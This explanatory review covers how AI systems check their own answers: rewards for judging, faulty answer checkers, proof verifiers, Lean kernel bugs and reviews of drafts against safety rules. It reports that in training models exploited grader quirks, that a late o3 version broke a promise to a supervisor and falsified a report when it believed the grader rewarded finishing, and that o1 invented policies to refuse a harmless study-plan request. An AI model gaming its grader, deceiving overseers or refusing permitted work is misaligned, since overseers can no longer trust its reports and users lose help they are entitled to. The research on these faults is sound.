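$$\hat r_v = \begin{cases} 2G_i/G & \text{for approving a correct solution} \\ 2G_c/G & \text{for rejecting a wrong one} \\ 0 & \text{for a mistaken verdict} \end{cases}$$

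where $G_c$ and $G_i$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in the group. If six of eight solutions are correct, approving one of those earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. A model that approves everything then averages 0.375, the same as one that rejects everything, while a perfect judge averages 0.75. Under the simple reward, approving everything would have averaged 0.75 too. It is unclear how much this weighting did in practice. If GRPO compares several verdicts on the same solution, they all share one multiplier, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

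Training a model both to solve problems and to check its solutions beat training it on solving alone in most of the tests. On AIME 2024, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 24.3 to 43.0 percent with training on both tasks, compared with 37.7 percent with training on solving alone. On 500 competition problems, a Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters scored 83.6 percent with both and 81.4 percent with solving alone. The Qwen model also judged 87.2 percent of its own solutions to those problems correctly, up from 73.2 percent before training. But if about 83.6 percent of those solutions were right, it would have done nearly as well by approving all of them. Using the model's verdicts to weight a vote over 16 solutions gave a score of 87.2 percent on the same problems, compared with 86.0 percent for a plain vote.

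In February 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), removed the reward for solving altogether. Their model still wrote solutions, but only to have something to judge:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program marks them against the answer key.
2. The system discards malformed or overlong solutions, and all problems on which every solution was wrong.
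3. From the rest it picks equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, spread over many different problems.
4. The model judges each one and earns a reward if its verdict matches the mark.

The table compares this with ordinary training on solving problems, for three Qwen2.5 models already trained to follow instructions. It shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems and average tokens per solution.

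| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better checking, since a model that can tell when something is wrong needs fewer pointless reviews. They tested this by having GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained to judge recovered from these mistakes much more often than the one trained to solve, which did little better than the untrained model. The improvement may also come partly from practice in solving, because judging a solution often requires working through the problem.

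The comparison would mean less if training on solving had achieved little, and the main results can't show whether it did because they leave out the untrained models. A separate test of the smallest model includes the untrained version and shows only small gains from either kind of training. With a majority vote over 32 solutions, the model solved 52.2 percent of the 500 competition problems untrained, 54.2 percent after training on solving and 55.2 percent after training on judging. The 7-billion-parameter model also did clearly worse on AIME 2025 after training on judging, at 11.7 percent, than after training on solving, at 18.1 percent.

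Alternating between the two tasks gave more consistent results. On average, it beat training on solving alone by 2.5 points for the smallest model, 0.9 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest, but it takes extra computation. Mixing both tasks into every update did less well, and with the largest model it did worse than training on solving alone.

### Does learning to solve also teach judgement?

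Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems does not make it correspondingly better at judging solutions. They had each model judge solutions written by a DeepSeek model. After training on solving, the smallest model's accuracy as a judge hardly changed (45.6 to 46.0 percent), and the middle one's fell from 59.8 to 55.2 percent. The conclusion fits the largest model less well, because its accuracy rose from 64.5 to 68.8 percent, close to the 69.5 percent it reached when trained on judging.

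Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *From Solving to Verifying*. Training a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters only to solve problems doubled its accuracy at judging its own solutions, from 16.2 to 32.9 percent. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the initial score suggests that the untrained model often failed to give a usable verdict. It had not yet learned to follow instructions, so much of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required form, which Chen and colleagues' models could already do.

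Wang and colleagues then added a reward for judging, weighted at a fifth of the reward for solving. A correct solution or verdict earned 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one −1.5. Judging accuracy rose further, to 37.1 percent, while solving accuracy stayed at about 38 percent. Nearly all of the extra gain in judging came from one set of 40 problems, where the score rose from 25 to 40 percent. The result only weakly supports the idea that rewarding judgement improves solving, but it shows that a small reward for judging need not harm solving.

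All of these methods need problems with an answer key. Mathematical proofs have none, so a trained verifier provided the rewards that taught DeepSeekMath-V2 to check its own proofs.

### When the reward is wrong

Grading against an answer key is only as reliable as the program that compares answers with it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four such programs, including two configurations of math-verify, a widely used library. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. The programs accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers, and the two configurations of math-verify disagreed on about half of them. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the default configuration's false rejections, although earlier reports had blamed the difficulty of reading mathematical notation.

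One program had the opposite fault: it accepted wrong answers because it allowed numbers to differ by up to 0.01 percent. When the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted any answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. A model trained with this program would get no extra reward for catching such an error. The audit doesn't show how much harm these faults do, because it involved no training and real models don't produce the rewritten answers at the rates Xin tested.

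Gupta and Joshi (2026) address that question in *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of 58 studies. They distinguish random errors, which are equally likely for all correct solutions and equally likely for all wrong ones, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the solution such as its format. For random errors, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong solutions is

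$$J = 1 - f - m$$

where $f$ is the rate of false acceptance and $m$ the rate of false rejection. If the verifier accepts 10 percent of wrong solutions and rejects 20 percent of correct ones, correct solutions earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so $J$ is 0.7. In an idealised analysis the model then learns at about 70 percent of the normal speed. It learns nothing when $J$ is zero and gets worse when $J$ is negative.

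Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on the 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when training has a fixed length or penalises changes to the model.

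Systematic errors do more harm when they reward wrong answers. Suppose all four solutions in a group are wrong, but the verifier accepts any that contains a certain word, and one does. That solution gets an advantage of +1.73, and every later round makes the word more common. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the review describes, built such faults into a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier approved answers containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a sound verifier. When it approved answers starting with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. A fault that worked only half the time did not cause this harm. The effect depended on how much reward the trick earned and how often the model used it by chance at the start.

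The same thing happens with faults that nobody planted. A language model used as a judge tended to approve responses that began like reasoning, and a model trained on its verdicts came to write "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. Agrawal and colleagues found that when a process verifier's scores replaced the answer key, the scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat or fell. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step meant that progress was delayed instead of stalling, but preventing collapse required one on every second step.

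Systematic false rejections withhold rewards from correct answers. This usually does less harm than rewarding wrong answers, but it still reduces accuracy. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Having a small learned verifier recheck only the rejected answers partly fixes the problem. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6 percent longer. Models also adapt to systematic false rejections, and one learned to answer in Chinese because its verifier rejected answers in English.

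A gain of a few points by a Qwen2.5 model on the 500 competition problems is weak evidence that a new reward has taught it to check its answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on these problems when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct, even though random rewards carry no information about which checks work. Some researchers think this happened because the update rule favours habits the model already has. Others think the model had seen the test problems before, since it could complete many of them from their first 60 percent. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, as did most of the experiments on rewarding judgement described above.

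### Checking for the grader

Even with an accurate reward, a model may learn to aim at satisfying its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rather than at being right. The two aims lead to the same behavior as long as the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart.

The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. For the other copy they said the reverse. Neither set described how AI models behave. If each copy then writes in the style that it believes the grader rewards, its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.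 The measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ is how often the style appears when the model believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ is how often it appears when the beliefs are reversed. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test.

Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later versions weren't simply more responsive to the documents in general.

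The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. By the formula above, $\Delta$ rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

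The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task did not create the behaviour. The belief that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated it. The trend was also weaker and less certain in two of the four main coding tests, and all four versions came from a single training run. That run left out safety training, so the results may not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

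The result matters for self-checking because a model can check whether an answer is likely to pass the grader instead of whether it solves the problem. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version's reasoning considered admitting that it couldn't finish the task honestly. The reasoning included the question "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and concluded that the tests would fail. The model then made the promise and broke it. Models may also do this without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

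## How do systems check proofs that have no answer key?

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. The problem already states the conclusion, so every attempt ends with the same one, and a program that compares final answers can't distinguish a good proof from a bad one. One attempt might write the numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and add them to get 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even. Another might conclude that the sum is always even because 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, but these examples prove nothing about other odd numbers.

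Even when a problem does have a final answer, bad reasoning can also reach it. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method fails on most fractions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with rewards for correct final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept invalid proofs when judging them. A system that works on proofs needs a verifier that examines the argument itself. The verifier can be a language model that reads ordinary mathematical prose or a formal checker that reads proofs written in code.

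### Training a verifier to grade proofs

Shao and colleagues, at the company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs. One of the company's earlier models wrote proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of them on three levels:

- 1 for a complete proof that justifies every step
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

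The first proof about odd numbers would get 1, and the one that relies on two examples would get 0. A proof that doesn't state that *a* and *b* are whole numbers might get 0.5.

The researchers then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score was $s$, and the verifier follows the required format, its reward is

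$$1 - |s' - s|$$

Because this reward depends only on the score, a verifier can earn full marks with a false criticism. For example, it could give the two-example proof a 0 on the grounds that 3 + 5 isn't 8. A generator that used this criticism to repair its proof would try to fix a step that was already right.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier, to judge the first verifier's criticisms. They trained it on mathematicians' grades of whether the flaws in a set of the first verifier's analyses were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second verifier's rating of its analysis, so a correct score based on an invented flaw receives little or no reward. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as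 before. However, the second verifier's ratings were also used in the training reward, so the rise may partly reflect the first verifier learning to write analyses that the second rates highly, whether or not they are more accurate.

### Rewarding a model for admitting flaws

Before it was trained in self-assessment, the generator had the opposite fault. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. But it could improve a proof when given outside criticism.

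Shao and colleagues therefore trained the generator, using GRPO, to follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself, and $m$ is the rating of its written assessment. The table shows the reward when $m$ is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
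|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A fatally flawed proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator labels it honestly and nothing if the generator calls it perfect. An honestly labeled bad proof still earns much less than a good proof, so the generator does best by finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes.

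The formula can give the highest reward for calling a proof perfect even when the generator is far from certain. Suppose a proof has a 60 percent chance of deserving 1 and a 40 percent chance of deserving 0. Leaving $m$ aside, a self-score of 1 earns an average of 60 percent of the available 0.24, a self-score of 0.5 earns 50 percent, and a self-score of 0 earns 40 percent.

The rewards also depend on the verifier's ability to see flaws, which becomes harder as the generator improves and its mistakes grow subtler. To keep the verifier up to date, Shao and colleagues built an automatic way to label new proofs:

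1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the second verifier gives several opinions, and a majority must confirm the flaw.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis turns up a real flaw, the proof gets 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians.

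In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if the verifier always misses a certain kind of error, the procedure labels proofs with that error as perfect and trains the next verifier on them.

### Refining a proof until no objection remains

A trained generator can revise a proof using its own assessments, in a loop like Self-Refine's. It stops when it gives the proof a score of 1 or runs out of attempts. Huang and Yang had already used a verify-and-refine pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems.

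Shao and colleagues had their proof generator make up to eight attempts in a row on 31 problems that countries had proposed for the 2024 IMO. Average proof quality rose substantially with the number of attempts. When the generator ran 32 separate series of attempts and picked the proof it scored highest, that proof was much better than the average one. The size of the improvement is uncertain because DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had been trained to score well with that verifier.

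For the hardest problems, the researchers used a much larger search in which one model both wrote and checked the proofs:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and then 64 analyses of each, which makes 4,096 analyses.
2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each of these with eight of its analyses, favouring those that report flaws.
4. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, which adds up to 512 new proofs to the pool.
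5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

The stopping rule is an extreme version of rejecting a proof on any objection. If each check had a 1 percent chance of raising a false objection to a correct proof, the proof would pass all 64 checks only about half the time. This is probably one reason the training against invented flaws mattered.

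Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs from the search. The model solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, and four of six and part of a fifth at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Across the three contests, it fully solved 20 of the 24 problems, and all 20 proofs had passed all 64 checks. On the other four, it usually identified real flaws in its own work. The mathematicians' grades are better evidence for the verifier than the verifier's own scores are, although people have already solved competition problems in a few hours.

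### Aletheia and the option to give up

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to research problems. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes its generator, verifier and reviser, all built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. The generator writes a candidate solution, and the verifier checks it. If the verifier judges the solution correct, it becomes the final output. If the solution needs minor fixes, the reviser makes them and sends it back to the verifier. If the solution is critically flawed, the generator starts again.

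Aletheia can also report that it has failed to solve a problem. Google's researchers found that this saved mathematicians time, since a wrong proof of a research-level claim can take an expert hours to refute. The system also searches the web, which helps it avoid made-up citations. On an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46 percent, while Deep Think by itself reached at most about 38 percent with more computation.

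In February 2026 Aletheia attempted First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Feng, Jung and colleagues report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that it solved six. The First Proof organisers did not grade that first set, so six isn't an official score.

The seventh problem shows how a flawed proof can get past such a verifier. Aletheia produced two versions of its solution, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one as valid and the other as invalid because of a well-hidden error. Aletheia outputs a solution only after its verifier approves it, so the verifier presumably missed this error. The researchers tested their own GPT-5.4-based checker on the invalid proof. They first had to state an assumption that specialists in the area take for granted, because the checker was otherwise likely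 to object to its absence and overlook the real error.

The organisers did grade solutions to a second set of ten problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They ran four AI systems themselves and had two or three specialists referee each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote it. Seven problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions. Two more received solutions that needed major repairs, and no system made real progress on the tenth.

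Referees noticed that the solutions often proved routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest step, calling it standard. Three of the four systems, multi-step programs built by university teams, tried to check their citations but still made many errors in them. One solution relied on a false lemma that it attributed to published papers. The referees couldn't find the lemma in those papers, and they found an explicit counterexample to it. Each system had to submit a solution to every problem, so some may have submitted work they would otherwise have withheld.

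### Separating the prover from the checker

The open-source system QED is designed to address several of these faults. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that a model tended to accept a proof it had just written, so they start QED's verifier in a new session and show it only the problem and the finished proof. The earlier experiment found that reviewing in a new session was only slightly better than a single review in the same session, so the new session may matter less than the order and detail of the checks.

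The verifier first examines the foundations of the proof:

1. It compares the statement that the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word. Models sometimes make a problem easier by adding an assumption or proving only a special case.
2. It checks that the proof covers every part of the problem.
3. It looks up each citation and confirms that the source contains the exact theorem and that the theorem's conditions hold.
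4. It checks that the smaller claims in the proof add up to the main one.

The verifier goes through the argument line by line only if the proof passes all of the earlier checks. The prover must mark each step that is both new and difficult and write it out in full, which makes it harder to hide a gap behind a word like "clearly". When a proof fails, another agent decides whether to repair the proof, change the plan or start over.

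Seven experts or expert groups supplied 18 research projects with no known solution, and QED solved five. In the runs that used GPT-5.5, QED's verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed that all 17 were correct.

Even if the 17 results were independent, a verifier whose accepted proofs were wrong 16 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of all 17 being correct. They probably weren't independent. *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026) reports that QED's verifier accepted 14 of 66 candidates in one project on fluid equations, and these may be among the 17. The experts reviewed the accepted proofs, so the record also doesn't measure how many of the 197 rejected ones were correct.

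An and colleagues report that in early versions a verifier often missed flaws in proofs written by the same model, even when the two ran in separate requests. Yet most of the successful runs used one model for every role. The structured checks may have made up for this weakness. The researchers removed some of these checks on two probability problems. Without citation checks, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes. Without the rule about marking difficult steps, the prover worked out the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half. Asking GPT-5.5 Pro directly produced no complete proof of either problem in ten attempts.

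A verifier that reads prose is most useful when the system can decline to answer. QED could be strict because it was allowed to return nothing, and it found no complete solution for 13 of the 18 projects. By contrast, the systems in First Proof's second round had to produce a document for every problem.

### What a formal proof checker guarantees

A formal proof checker can remove nearly all doubt about whether a proof is valid. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. In Lean, the most popular checker among mathematicians, a person or model writes a statement and its proof in a programming language. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions or theorems it has already accepted,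 so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Mathlib, a shared library for Lean, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can use, so authors don't have to start from the axioms. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing the word "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes what they are trying to prove. Lean can list every axiom and gap that a theorem depends on, so reviewers can find either one quickly.

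Because the kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof, a system can try thousands of candidates and return the first one that passes. Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, the same number as DeepSeekMath-V2.

However, Lean also rejects many correct proofs, because it doesn't accept any argument that leaves a step to the reader. Filling in every step used to take a huge effort. Hales's theorem about the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 years of human work to formalise, but in 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. Some systems now combine prose checking with formal checking. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), one agent writes and checks a proof in prose until it finds no more errors, and a second agent translates the result into Lean and fills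 in the gaps.

### Errors in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, because the copy used was a week old and had a different bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers repaired the kernel within about an hour of receiving a clear report.

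In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worthwhile and knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that another search with an AI system had found more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. This weakens Paulson's objection, as does the Collatz case, which needed two unrelated bugs at once.

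Lean has since gained stronger protection from four additional checkers that come with the software, described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Another, con-ron, uses the same method in a different programming language, to guard against faults in the software that runs con-leche. Breitner, who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

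### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and } n \ge 3$$

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would pass. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof. For example, a theorem about every whole number that is both even and odd is true no matter what it claims, because no such numbers exist.

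A reader also has to check that the code covers the result in question. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announced a solution to a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a corollary from the paper.

Definitions can make this work much longer. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. The author considers the successful proof the best evidence that they are right, because wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

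A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. An AI translator may repair or replace a faulty argument to get the code accepted. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, because the Lean proof and the written proof don't correspond. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result is about all possible texts, so experts can still check whether one particular Lean statement expresses the intended theorem. If it does, a valid Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, even if the written proof has a flaw.

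### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how little can remain for people to check. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \neq -2, -4, -6, \ldots, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $s$ is a complex number and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is its real part. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

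1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem in Alpöge's code.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron.

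Only the first of these depended on people's reading of the mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. The checkers worked from an exported copy of the proof that can't run as a program, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

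Individual mathematicians repeated the tests. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) published a table of each check and its result in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the checker nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the proof relies on. On November 25, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers in a five-hour run.

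Explaining the proof to people is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's draft account in ordinary mathematical language, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen intermediate claims but doesn't yet contain a full proof of any of them.

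## Can a model review a draft against rules of conduct before it answers?

Some correct answers break a developer's rules. A model may know how to break into a neighbour's wifi network, for example, but be forbidden to explain it. Other rules concern honesty, such as a ban on inventing references. A model that checks its answers against such rules can make the same two mistakes as any other verifier. False acceptance lets a harmful answer through. False rejection makes the model refuse a harmless request, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", an example from OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1. A useful test has to measure both mistakes, because a model can avoid either one completely by refusing everything or answering everything.

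### Turning reviewed drafts into training data

An early method, Constitutional AI, put the review into training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The system picks one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer. The model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
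3. The model rewrites the answer and advises against the hacking.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four rewrites.
5. The developers train a model on the prompts paired with the rewritten answers.

This review loop resembles Self-Refine's, but it produces training data. The trained model can then give the better answer without reviewing a draft first. In a later stage, a model uses a principle to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices train a scorer that supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. People labelled which answers were helpful, but not which were harmful.

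The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. Later rewrites scored as even less harmful, but also as less helpful. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Asking it for a rewrite without any criticism worked about as well, probably because the prompts were chosen to provoke harm, so most drafts needed changing. Too much reinforcement learning made the models harsh, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

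### Teaching a model the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of its policies, so that it can recall the relevant one in its chain of thought and apply it before replying. Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce training data but doesn't teach the model their text. In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 a coded message. The model decodes it, finds a request for a payment method that the police can't trace, goes through the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

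The first stage of training teaches by imitation:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It adds the text of the relevant policy to each prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought and a reply that draw on the policy.
3. A judge model that can also read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples. The model now has to supply the policy from memory.

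The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts, and the same judge, again given the policy, helps set the reward. Nobody has to write or label the replies by hand.

OpenAI's system card compares o1, which had this training, with the older GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of replies that were harmful or needlessly refused a request.

| Test | Mistake | GPT-4o | o1 |
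|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | Harmful reply | 28.7 | 8.0 |
| Toxic conversations from real users | Harmful reply | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | Needless refusal | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Requests with text and images | Harmful reply | 1 | 4 |
| Requests with text and images | Needless refusal | 52 | 4 |

On text, o1 gave fewer harmful replies and refused fewer harmless requests. With images, it refused harmless requests far less often but gave harmful replies slightly more often. The two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the comparison can't show how much of the change the training caused.

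A model that recalls policies from memory can also invent them. OpenAI had GPT-4o look for deception in about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. In 91 of them, or 0.09 percent, the model made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be academic "doping". The count is rough, because GPT-4o was only 92 percent accurate on a small test set and OpenAI used artificial prompts.

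### Checking the draft instead of the request

In the example of the coded message, the model mostly examined the request, which may fail when a user hides a harmful request inside a story or behind an innocent-sounding purpose. Cao, Xu and colleagues argue in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2026) that the harm is easier to see in the answer. They train a model to summarise its intended answer in its chain of thought, check the summary against the safety policies, and then answer or refuse. For requests that involve self-harm, the model learns to write a supportive reply instead of a refusal.

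The user sees only what follows the check. A developer would need to keep the chain of thought hidden because it may contain harmful material. The check also slows down answers to ordinary questions, so Cao and colleagues trained another version to skip it when a question is plainly harmless. Their full training set has about 80,000 examples, but training on 500 gave comparable results.

Reviewing a draft helps only if the model can recognise a harmful one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, found that models trained to behave safely often can't. They asked a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters to judge whether answers were safe. Its F1 score was 71.1 percent before safety training, but fell to 53.9 percent after training on examples of safe replies with reasoning about policies. Random guessing would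 be expected to score 60.4 percent.

The researchers then trained the original model to review answers but not to write them. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed them for violations and gave verdicts. After training on about 6,000 of these reviews, which covered both safe and unsafe answers, the model's F1 rose to 89.3 percent. That figure partly measures agreement with Claude Sonnet 4, which also supplied the verdicts that counted as correct in the test.

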